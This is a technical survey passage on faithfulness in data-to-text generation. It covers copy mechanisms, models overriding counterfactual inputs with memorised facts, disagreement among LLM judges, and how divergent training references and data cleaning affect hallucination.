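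The older studies give the clearest evidence about copying in models without pre-training, where its effect is large. They also show a large benefit from pre-training, most clearly in the GPT-2 experiment that kept the switch in place. When copying was added to pre-trained models, BART with a trained prefix did worse, the BERT-based model barely changed, and T5 with placeholders made fewer wrong inferences. None of these models had more than a few billion parameters, and most had well under one billion.

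### Copy mechanisms in recent large models

Researchers have returned to copy mechanisms in the past two years, though mostly to reproduce long passages exactly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, added a component called CopyGen to two Qwen3 models and a Ministral model, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, without changing the models' own weights. CopyGen works in three steps:

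1. It checks whether the last few tokens written match a stretch of the input. If they do, a small trained network decides whether to start copying.
2. A second small network proposes how many of the following input tokens to copy.
3. The language model scores each proposed token. CopyGen compares the token's score with that of the best alternative, adds a learned correction and accepts tokens until one falls below the threshold.

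The correction matters because most errors happen where the two scores are close. In one example, a model copying a random key changed "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of an otherwise correct string. CopyGen raised the score of the right token just enough to prevent this. In other cases, it lowers a score to stop the model from copying past the end of the requested passage.

The table gives the average percentage of passages that the three models reproduced without error. CopySpan, which Zhang and colleagues trained on top of the same models, is a pointer-generator that copies whole stretches of text.

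| System | Contracts | Scientific articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| With CopySpan | 3.3 | 19.5 | 85.0 | 20.4 |
| With CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 |
| Fine-tuned model with CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 |

CopyGen raised average accuracy across all four tasks from 51.9% to 70.3%, while CopySpan lowered it to 32.1%. The effect of a copy mechanism therefore depends heavily on its design and training, as it did for BART.

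Fine-tuning without a copy mechanism helped even more, especially on contracts, where the models had to find the right clause and put it into a structured format. Much of the original failure on contracts was probably in choosing what to copy and how to present it. After fine-tuning, CopyGen added only 0.4 points on average for contracts, articles and code, but 14 points for random keys. Most of the gain on random keys came from the smallest model, which rose from 56% to 90%. One would expect this pattern if pre-training makes ordinary text easy to copy but helps little with arbitrary characters.

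In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with a copy mechanism from the start of pre-training. An extra output component points to earlier tokens, and the final probabilities mix copying with ordinary generation, much as in a pointer-generator. They compared these models with others trained on the same data without the component.

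In one test, the models had to find a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler text. For models with full attention, adding the copy component raised accuracy from 49.7% to 54.8%. For models whose attention reached back only 256 tokens per layer, it raised accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%, because the copy component could still reach the whole text. The models with copying also reproduced repeated random sequences better. They had fewer induction heads (4 instead of 13 to 15 on sequences of 128 tokens), apparently because the copy component did part of those heads' work.

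The benefit extended beyond copied words. Godey and Artzi trace most of it to the output layer, which turns a fairly short vector into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. During training, the correction for each mistake passes back through this layer and loses most of its information. Copying provides a second path for these corrections, and when Godey and Artzi blocked them from passing back through it, most of the improvement disappeared. Models that read and write single bytes, which need only 257 output scores, did not improve at all. A copy mechanism can therefore help a modern model partly by making it easier to train, an effect the older experiments could not detect.

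*CoCoLex* (2025) applies a related method to legal text. At each step, the method compares the model's internal state with the states stored for words in the source documents, then raises the probability of the words whose states match most closely. The weight given to copying depends on an estimate of confidence.

None of these newer experiments had a model write a report from a table, which calls for a different kind of copying. A match report needs many short names and numbers, each from a different cell, whereas a contract clause or a random key is one long string that the model must reproduce exactly. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* that large models already copy names from their prompts reliably when they answer questions. An added copy mechanism would therefore probably help most with product codes, account numbers and other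 long strings that a model cannot predict from its pre-training. CopyGen would do little to prevent a swapped name, because it starts copying only after the model has written the first few tokens of a passage, when the model has already chosen between Okoro and Brandt.

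## When knowledge from pre-training overrides the input

Dana Okoro and Mila Brandt are invented, so a model can get the name of the player who scored 24 points only from the table. But most data-to-text inputs describe real people and places that also appear in the model's pre-training data. Given the triple "Italy, capital, Rome", a model would probably write "Rome" even if it attended to the wrong part of the input. In the log-odds account of copying, pre-training adds to the support for the right word. If the input instead gives Milan as Italy's capital, pre-training still favours "Rome", and the support from the input has to outweigh it. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

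Fine-tuning does little to prevent the problem. The facts in a dataset like WebNLG are mostly true, so the model gets the same training signal for "Rome" whether it copied the word from the input or produced it from pre-training knowledge.

### Writing from shuffled facts

Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, tested how much a model needs its input to show which names and relations belong together. They fine-tuned one T5-small on inputs that showed this only through the order of the labels, as in "Italy • capital • Rome", and another on the same labels in random order.

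The experiment covered WebNLG and two other datasets. One, AGENDA, pairs graphs of scientific terms with research paper abstracts. The other uses abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for writing a sentence's meaning as a graph of who does what to whom.

| BLEU of T5-small | WebNLG | AGENDA | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in order | 63.41 | 19.86 | 36.83 |
| Labels shuffled | 61.54 | 19.08 | 15.56 |

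On WebNLG, shuffling the input lowered the score by less than 2 points. One shuffled input contained facts about Italy and arrabbiata sauce, starting with "Rome • Italy • Italy • language • capital". The model still correctly wrote that the capital is Rome, the language is Italian and Sergio Mattarella is the leader. Ribeiro and colleagues think the model matches the names with sentences it saw in pre-training or fine-tuning. Some of these facts require hardly any memory, though, because "Italian language" is the only label in the list that could go with "language".

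This would not work for the Herons. Shuffling the players' rows leaves two names, two "points", two "rebounds" and the numbers 24, 7, 15 and 11. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the numbers to the players' statistics, and the model could not have learned the right one from pre-training.

The 21-point loss on AMR is harder to interpret because the experiment does not separate several possible explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that AMR sentences are less predictable than WebNLG's, which mostly express common knowledge. But they also note that AMR graphs are much larger (29 nodes on average, against 7) and that the usual order of an AMR graph partly follows the word order of the sentence. The small loss on AGENDA is probably weak evidence about memory, since the abstracts contain a lot that is not in the graphs.

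On WebNLG, the two models did about equally well with a single triple, but the gap between them grew with the number of triples. It was even larger for subject categories absent from the fine-tuning data. Some of the knowledge that made up for the missing structure may therefore have come from fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave both models a few false facts, made by reversing true ones. The table shows what the models wrote for the six false inputs in the paper. Two of these inputs also included a true fact, which the table leaves out.

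| False input | Model trained on ordered labels | Model trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, capital, Germany | Repeated it | Berlin is the capital of Germany |
| Rome, capital, Italy | Repeated it | Rome is the capital of Italy |
| Austin, capital, Texas | Repeated it | Austin is the capital of Texas |
| US, part of, California | Repeated it | California is part of the United States |
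| Leinster, part of, Dublin | Repeated it | Repeated it |
| United States, part of, Amarillo, Texas | Amarillo is part of the United States | Amarillo is part of the United States |

The model trained on shuffled labels corrected five of the six facts. But the shuffling had trained it to ignore label order, so it could not distinguish "Berlin, capital, Germany" from "Germany, capital, Berlin" and had to guess, which it did incorrectly for Leinster, the Irish province that contains Dublin.

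The model trained on ordered labels had the information it needed, but it repeated five of the six false facts in its input and corrected only the one about Amarillo. One example from a very small model shows that such a correction can happen, but not how often. The correction may not require knowledge of Amarillo, since a city is much more likely to be part of a country than the other way round.

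### Training models to use the structure

*Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation* (Hoyle, Marasović and Smith, 2020) argues that the AMR shuffle test cannot establish whether a model can read a graph. Ribeiro and colleagues had removed the parentheses that mark an AMR graph's structure and rearranged only the labels, so the result mainly shows that the order of the labels helps predict the order of the words.

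In their own test, Hoyle and colleagues changed only the order of the facts in the input. They fine-tuned T5-base on WebNLG and T5-large on AMR, either keeping each graph in its usual order or shuffling it randomly on every pass through the data.

| BLEU on test inputs | Trained on usual order | Trained on random orders |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, familiar categories, usual order | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| WebNLG, familiar categories, random order | 54.0 | 59.4 |
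| WebNLG, new categories, usual order | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| WebNLG, new categories, random order | 39.2 | 42.4 |
| AMR, usual order | 43.5 | 40.9 |
| AMR, random order | 22.9 | 39.8 |

A model trained only on the usual order did much worse when the order changed, although the input contained the same facts. Training on random orders recovered most of the loss but lowered the score on AMR graphs in their usual order by 2.6 points. Some of the lower scores may not reflect factual errors, since BLEU also gives a lower score to a correct text that presents the facts in a different order from the reference.

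Hoyle and colleagues then added training exercises in which the model had to fill in hidden parts of a graph or put a rearranged graph back into its usual order. With only 1,000 AMR examples, hiding the graph's nodes raised BLEU from 24.3 to 29.6. Hiding words in the sentences, rather than nodes, raised it to 27.7, so a large part of the gain did not depend on the graph. With all 36,000 examples, the best exercise added only 0.6 points, and a separate measure of meaning did not change.

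They also compared 100 texts from the ordinary model with those from a model trained to restore the usual order. In three cases, only the ordinary model reversed a relation. One input described an investment yield that fell from 8.22% to 8.19%, and the ordinary model wrote that it "fell to 8.22 percent from 8.19 percent". Such training can therefore help a model follow the structure of its input. But none of these inputs was deliberately false, so the experiment did not test whether the model would follow the input's structure when it contradicted a fact learned in pre-training.

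### True, false and fictional inputs

The GEM 2024 shared task, a competition for data-to-text systems, tested this on a larger scale. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report the results for English and Spanish. The inputs had two to seven triples from DBpedia or Wikidata, and each came in three versions:

- A factual input might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961.
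- The counterfactual version replaces names or values with others of the same kind, so that Lady Gaga is born in 1961.
- The fictional version uses invented ones, such as a Wonyer Lator born in 4397.

Paid raters scored the texts from 1 to 7 on several criteria. The table shows their average scores for whether a text contained *only* information from the input. The last two columns give the drop from factual to counterfactual inputs, according to the human raters and four LLM judges.

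| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional | Drop, people | Drop, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (rules and Mixtral) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (rules and Mistral) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (Mistral) | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| OSU CompLing (Llama 2) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules and T5) | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
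| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The five systems with a language model lost an average of 0.45 points on counterfactual inputs, while the purely rule-based system lost 0.08. Since the rule-based system expressed the same false facts, its small drop suggests that the larger drop was not mainly due to raters disliking false statements. The five systems' scores for omissions fell less, by an average of 0.20 points.

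However, the drop doesn't only measure how often the models corrected facts from memory. Raters also found most systems less grammatical on counterfactual inputs, and the systems' accuracy scores tended to rise and fall with their language scores, so some of the drop may reflect awkward wording. Fictional inputs also lowered the five systems' scores, by 0.35 on average, even though a model has no memorized facts about invented people. Unfamiliar content therefore seems to cause problems even when it doesn't conflict with what a model has memorized.

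In Spanish, the three systems lost between 0.28 and 0.48 points on counterfactual inputs, and less or nothing on fictional ones. This is closer to the pattern expected from a context-memory conflict, but three systems are too few to be conclusive.

The LLM judges' scores dropped only about a third as much as the human raters' scores. The LLM judges gave many texts the top score of 7, which left little room for differences.

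### Local facts from the Czech Republic and Slovakia

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeated the GEM task's three-way comparison with nine newer open-weight models. They used questions native speakers had written about local facts in Czech and Slovak Wikipedia articles, because models are less likely to have memorised these facts than those in well-known benchmarks. A language model turned the questions and answers into 1,023 factual inputs of one to nine triples, from which the researchers made 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional versions.

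Each model produced 11,388 texts, describing every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers. The models had instructions to use only the triples and to keep all numbers and dates exactly as given. In a separate task, they classified each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, which gives some indication of whether they could detect a conflict.

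An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored how faithful the texts were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Inputs classified correctly | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.2% | 4.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.8% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 52.0% | 4.90 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.3% | 4.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.4% | 4.77 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.5% | 4.46 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36.2% | 4.12 |
| Tiny Aya | 33.1% | 3.66 |
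| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 3.49 |

Random guessing would classify about a third of the inputs correctly, so the smallest models had little useful knowledge of these facts. Larger models recognised more of the facts and wrote more faithfully. The next table compares the three kinds of input, using only the 912 facts that had all three versions. The large group is gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 122B, and the small group is the last three models in the table above.

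| Model size | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual inputs lowered scores by 0.049 points overall. Under the judge's guidelines, a single wrong value lowers a text's score by one point, so the drop is equivalent to one more text in about 20 having such an error. For the large models, it is about one in 50. The output language affected scores much more. Small models averaged 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, where they often failed to write a sentence in the right language.

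An input cannot contradict a fact the model never learned, so the obscure facts in this dataset could hide a stronger effect on well-known ones. The classification task provides a partial check. Large models scored 4.94 on inputs they had classified as factual and 4.92 on inputs they had classified as counterfactual. These models usually reported an input faithfully even when they could tell it was false.

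The gap was wider for small models, at 3.88 against 3.44, but two of the three did better on the inputs they considered counterfactual. The group's gap therefore depends largely on how often each model used each label, and is poor evidence that noticing a false fact made the models less faithful.

Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro write the texts. It scored 4.94 on factual inputs and 4.91 on counterfactual ones, although it classified only 49% of the inputs correctly.

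Some errors clearly came from memory. Given a counterfactual input that dated the 1620 Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. It also rejected 1848, the release date given for an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Tiny Aya received a triple giving Austria's short name as "PIENAP", but it omitted that name and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe.

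The researchers then tried to prevent such errors with a stronger instruction. It warned that some inputs deliberately contradicted common knowledge and told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, without correcting it or adding a disclaimer. The average score fell by only 0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical to the earlier ones. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.19, but the largest changes in individual scores came from formatting in Upper Sorbian. The original prompt already told the models to use only the triples, which may be why the stronger instruction had so little effect.

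### How the choice of judge changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues first used DeepSeek V4 Pro as their judge. With that judge, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177, more than three times Kimi's figure on the same texts. That would have looked like solid evidence of a context-memory conflict.

To choose between the judges, the researchers scored 540 texts themselves and used them to refine the judge's instructions. They later scored another 108 texts that they had not used for this. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human scores as a weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

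| Judge | 540 texts used for refinement | 108 new texts | Identical scores on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

DeepSeek agreed least with people, even though the researchers had used it to refine the instructions. They chose Kimi because using Claude Opus 5 for more than 100,000 texts would have been too expensive.

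The judges differed even more on hallucinations. The next table gives the percentage of texts in which each judge found unsupported information, grouped by how the writing model had classified the input.

| Model size | Judge | Classified as factual | As fictional | As counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Kimi | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Large | DeepSeek | 3.2% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Medium | Kimi | 1.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
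| Medium | DeepSeek | 6.9% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| Small | Kimi | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Small | DeepSeek | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

DeepSeek flagged about 15 times as many hallucinations as Kimi in the texts that large models wrote from inputs classified as counterfactual. Kimi flagged wrong names and values in large models' texts at almost the same rate for all three classes, between 0.6% and 0.7%. Small models more often used the wrong language or left the triples unchanged, which Kimi flagged in 21% to 35% of their texts.

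Even the small penalty in Kimi's scores may come partly from Kimi's judging. On the texts that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual inputs but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference, 0.19, is almost four times the penalty of 0.049. These texts included an unusually large share of difficult cases, so one cannot simply subtract 0.19 from the penalty, but the true penalty could well be zero.

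The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek's result arose because it marked down statements that contradicted its pre-training knowledge, despite an instruction never to penalise implausible content. When the researchers told DeepSeek which inputs were counterfactual, its scores for them rose by 0.25, but its overall agreement with people got worse. When they asked it to classify the sentences, it classified 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual. It scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual only slightly lower than those it classified as factual, much as people did.

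### How the task affects reliance on memory

Other recent work has found much stronger conflicts. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. They built a separate test set for each of six models, using only questions that the model answered consistently across different wordings of the prompt. A passage that contradicted the model's answer was therefore likely to conflict with something it had learned.

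One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage could support the model's answer, contradict it plausibly (Mars's gravity caused the grooves) or contradict it absurdly (they formed during a dance party). The effect depended on the task:

- When the models only had to extract a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference.
- When they had to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, had the largest gap, with accuracy about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for supportive ones.
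- When they had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with a supportive passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. With an absurd one it was 71.8%.

The same model could therefore rely too much on memory in one task and too much on the input in another. Describing a few triples is close to extraction, because the input already contains everything the sentence must include. This would explain why Kochelka and colleagues found such a small effect. The multiple-choice format of the question-answering task may also have made the problem worse by showing the model competing answers, which it doesn't see when describing a triple.

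Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage made models follow it more closely. This often worked at least as well as adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's answer. A drawback is that when models still made errors, they tended to choose whichever answer appeared most often. Nobody in these studies tried repeating the triples in a data-to-text prompt.

Judging a text against its input also requires a model to set aside what it has learned. When Sun and colleagues checked 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). In one case, the model under test repeated the passage's recommendation of motor oil for toothache, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

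### Why the early and recent findings differ

Ribeiro and colleagues' shuffle test differs from the later tests with false inputs because shuffling removes information, so the model has to fill the gap with remembered facts or a plausible guess. A false input contains everything the model needs, and the model makes an error only if something else outweighs the input. T5-small's good results on shuffled WebNLG inputs show that it could use what it had learned, but not that it would do so when the input was clear. On false inputs with the labels in order, it mostly reproduced the input's content.

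The models and their instructions have also changed. T5-small learned the task from mostly true examples, and its prompt had no instructions for handling false ones. The smallest model in Kochelka and colleagues' study has 28 times as many parameters, and its prompt included explicit instructions not to add or change facts. Size probably helps, since the counterfactual penalty was about 0.07 for the small models and 0.02 for the large ones. But nobody in these studies ran the old and new models on the same false inputs, so the effects of size, training and instructions can't be separated.

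The GEM results came between the other two and show the largest drop in faithfulness scores. They come from human raters, while Kochelka and colleagues' main result comes from an LLM judge. In the GEM task, scores from LLM judges dropped less than human scores, whereas Kimi favoured factual texts more than people did. No standard correction would therefore make the two studies comparable.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the data-to-text studies measured whether errors become more common as a fact becomes better known, as they should if memory matters. Berlin and the Battle of White Mountain appear far more often in pre-training data than most of the local facts in the Czech and Slovak dataset. The false inputs also came from random swaps, which can produce very large errors, such as dating a seventeenth-century battle to 2013. Real databases are more likely to contain small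 errors, such as 1621 for 1620. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that plausibility can change how a model treats a contradiction, but their study did not test data-to-text generation.

Reasoning could also change the results in either direction. Kochelka and colleagues ran their models with reasoning off or set low. A model that reasons for longer might check each value against the input more carefully, or it might correct more values that look wrong. Researchers could test this by changing well-known dates by one year and by several centuries, then counting how often each model restores the original date with and without reasoning.

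## How training texts that go beyond their data teach models to invent

Fine-tuning can teach a model to add facts that are not in its input. In WikiBio, the table for the cyclist Kian Emadi gives a name, a discipline and a team, but no date of birth or nationality. The reference text is "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". Training on this pair rewards the model for generating a birth date and nationality it was not given. Researchers call this mismatch between the table and the reference text "divergence".

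A copy mechanism does not prevent a model from learning to invent. When the next word of the reference is missing from the table, a pointer-generator cannot copy it, but training still rewards the model for generating it from its vocabulary.

### Why the best-fitting model invents

Suppose 40% of the references for a group of similar tables add a nationality, and nothing in the tables shows which ones will. Let θ be the probability that the model gives to adding one. Its average training loss for this choice is

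$$L(\theta) = -0.4\ln\theta - 0.6\ln(1-\theta)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{0.4}{\theta} + \frac{0.6}{1-\theta} = 0, \qquad \theta = 0.4$$

At that point the loss is 0.67. A model that adds a nationality only 1% of the time has a loss of 1.85, so training pushes it to invent one more often.

When the model adds a nationality, it must also select which one. If 80% of the nationalities added in the training texts are "British", the best-fitting model writes "British" in 80% of its own additions, even when the cyclist is French. Some of these guesses will be true, but the table doesn't support any of them.

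How often the additions appear in the output depends on the decoding method. If a model has a 40% probability of adding a nationality for each person, random sampling adds one to about 40% of the texts, while greedy decoding adds none because leaving it out is more probable. If the probability is instead 70% for cyclists and 10% for an equal number of politicians, random sampling still adds a nationality to about 40% of the texts, but greedy decoding adds one for every cyclist and no politicians, which is half of the texts.

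Likewise, if 40% of the references omit a restaurant's price, the best-fitting model assigns a 40% probability to omitting it.

### How much divergence the datasets contain

The estimate that 62% of WikiBio references contain extra information comes from majority votes among three workers per reference. Agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30), and Dhingra and colleagues found that the workers sometimes disagreed about what one can reasonably infer from a table. Still, annotators in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar result, rating only 32% of WikiBio references as fully factual. Most references therefore contain something unsupported, though an automatic method in the same work flagged only about 24% of their words.

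ToTTo shows how much work it takes to remove divergence by hand. Parikh and colleagues first paired tables with Wikipedia sentences automatically, for example when both contained the same number. In 30% of the pairs, the table supported no part of the sentence. For the rest, annotators highlighted the supporting cells and deleted every phrase they did not support. This changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. In a sentence about a town's 17,219 inhabitants, for example, annotators deleted the shares above and below the age of 20, which were not in the table. The annotators then replaced unclear pronouns with names, and a second group corrected the grammar.

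Texts that people write specifically for a dataset can also diverge from the data they describe. About 40% of the examples in E2E leave out or add information, according to a manual check by its creators.

### What cleaning did to errors in E2E

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, cleaned E2E by changing the inputs instead of the texts. A script searched each text for the restaurant's attributes and rewrote the input to match. For example, the input for the coffee shop Cotto had a riverside location and a price, but the writer put the shop in the city centre and left out the price. The script changed the location in the input to the city centre and removed the price. In a sample of 200 corrected examples, 19.5% still had an error.

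They then trained TGen, a neural system without pre-training, on different versions of the data. An optional reranker chose the candidate output that best matched the input. The table shows slot error rates on the original test set.

| Training data | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
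| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Cleaning the data reduced errors more than the reranker did, and BLEU hardly changed when the reranker was on. But almost all the errors were omissions. In 100 outputs that Dušek and colleagues checked by hand, the system trained on the original data left out 22 facts and added none. E2E is therefore good evidence that models learn the mismatches in their training data, but weak evidence about whether they learn to invent facts.

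The test set left little room for invention in any case, because its inputs have an average of 6.91 of the eight possible attributes, usually leaving only about one to add. On the cleaned test set, whose inputs vary more, correcting only the additions lowered the rate of added attributes without the reranker from 0.34% to 0.02%, as expected, though the rate was already low.

Cleaning also raised the number of different training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, which may account for some of the improvement. One system, SC-LSTM, barely improved (from 31.5% to 29.4%), so clean data did little to help a model that handled the task badly for other reasons.

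### Labelling examples by how much they add

A script of this kind needs a small domain in which it can recognise every value. For WikiBio, *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) left the data as they were and began every training input with one of five tags showing how much unsupported content the reference contained. Each tag covered a fifth of the examples. When generating new text, the model always received the tag for the least unsupported content.

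In the nationality example, suppose that 0%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the references in the five groups add a nationality. The average is still 40%, but a model that reads the tags can learn a separate rate for each group. The lowest tag can then be used to prompt the model for texts like those that add nothing. The model still learns vocabulary and grammar from all the examples.

Filippova tried two ways of scoring the references. The simpler one is the share of the reference's words that are not in the table. If $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the table and the reference, then

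$$\text{hal}_{\text{WO}} = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

Kian Emadi's reference has 11 different words, of which only "kian", "emadi" and "track" are in the table, so its score is 8/11, or 0.73. This is too high, because it counts "is" and "a" as unsupported, as well as "cyclist", even though the table says "cycling".

The other score compares two models trained on the same references. One sees the table and the other does not. A word $y_t$ counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different word $\hat y_t$ and gives $y_t$ a lower probability than the model without the table does:

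$$\text{hal}_{\text{LM}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[\hat y_t \neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p_{\text{LM}}(y_t) > p_{\text{LM}_x}(y_t)\right]$$

Suppose a table lists the occupation "writer" but no nationality, and the reference says "is a French writer". After "is a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability, so it gives "French" less probability than the model without the table does. "French" therefore counts as unsupported.

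This score allows for paraphrase and simple inference, but it also counts anything predictable as supported. One reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, and its score is zero even though the table mentions neither Yugoslavia nor an occupation. Filippova points out that the clubs in the table imply the occupation. A nationality guessed from a person's name or clubs could also count as supported, particularly since the model that sees the table was also trained on divergent references.

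People then rated outputs for 200 test tables. "Faithful" here allowed facts that follow from ordinary background knowledge.

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Both kinds of tag helped considerably. Tags based on word overlap gave the most faithful texts, while tags based on comparing two models gave a smaller gain without reducing the number of cells covered.

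Filippova also trained the system on only the cleanest fifth of the data, as measured by word overlap. Compared with training on all the data, PARENT precision hardly changed, from 75.9 to 76.3, but recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. With tags from word overlap, precision was 79.5 and recall 40.9. The system was a recurrent network without pre-training, so it had to learn to write from these examples alone, and the discarded four-fifths evidently contained something useful.

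### Labelling individual words

A single tag for Kian Emadi's reference does not show that the table supports his name and sport but not his birth date and nationality, so Rebuffel and colleagues labelled each word. Their method gives a noun, adjective or number a score of 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise, the score depends on how often the word occurs with one of the table's entries across the dataset, so "cyclist" can score above zero if the table contains "cycling". The method then averages the scores within each phrase that expresses one idea, and labels the whole phrase unsupported if the average is 0.4 or less.

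Compared with human labels, about 81% of the words it flagged were really unsupported, but it found only 60% of the unsupported words.

The labels do not change how much each word counts in the training loss. They control which parts of the model are active. The model has three recurrent networks, or branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each step it adds up their internal states with weights that sum to 1:

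$$d_t = \omega_c\, d_t^{c} + \omega_h\, d_t^{h} + \omega_f\, d_t^{f}$$

For a supported word in training, the weights are 0.5 for content, 0 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency. For an unsupported word, the content and hallucination weights swap. In the sentence "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table does not give a nationality, so the content branch is off while the model learns "Italian". The hallucination branch learns to add such unsupported words instead, and a user can lower its weight when generating text.

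Turning the branch off completely was not the best setting. With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, PARENT precision on validation data was slightly lower than with the branch off (79.0 against 80.4), but recall was higher (46.4 against 45.0).

On the WikiBio test set, the share of words flagged as hallucinated fell from 4.2% for a standard model with copying to 1.4% for the three-branch model. The same labelling method produced both the training labels and this measure, so human ratings are the better test. Annotators judged 300 tables, each with a reference and three outputs.

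| Text | Fully factual | Table cells covered | Fluent or mostly fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 32.0% | 4.47 | 98.7% |
| Earlier model with the highest BLEU | 55.0% | 4.45 | 97.4% |
| Standard model, flagged words deleted from training texts | 86.1% | 4.07 | 93.5% |
| Three-branch model | 76.6% | 4.46 | 99.6% |

Deleting the flagged words gave the most factual texts, but also the barest. For the scholar Wayne Dynes, the resulting model wrote only that Dynes "is a professor". The three-branch model also gave a date of birth and further occupations from the table. Rebuffel and colleagues present this example as a success, but the model also called Dynes American, which the table does not say. The labelling method may have contributed to this error, since it can give credit to "American" for often occurring with other entries.

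They also trained the models on ToTTo's unrevised sentences. Annotators rated 56% of the three-branch model's texts as fully factual, compared with 50% for the model trained on data with words deleted, 32% for the one using Filippova's word-overlap tags and 21% for the standard model. Deleting words left so many broken sentences in the training data that only 9% of that model's texts were fully fluent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 34 texts, in which the gap between 56% and 50% would be two texts.

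### Training only on the most faithful examples

Neither of these systems used pre-training. In *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested BART, a pre-trained model, on WikiPerson, a set of about 250,000 Wikipedia biographies that average more than four sentences. They used software to find names, places, dates and similar items in each text, and counted any that matched nothing in the table as hallucinated. Annotators agreed with 93.7% of these decisions. The method misses other kinds of invention, such as a wrong verb.

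They ranked the training examples by hallucinated items per token and fine-tuned BART either on the examples with the fewest or on random samples of the same size.

| Training examples | Hallucinated items per 100 tokens | PARENT | BLEU | Table records covered | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 8.7 | 51.9 | 11.2 | 88.7% | 50 |
| Best 1% | 1.5 | 49.7 | 7.4 | 90.3% | 32 |
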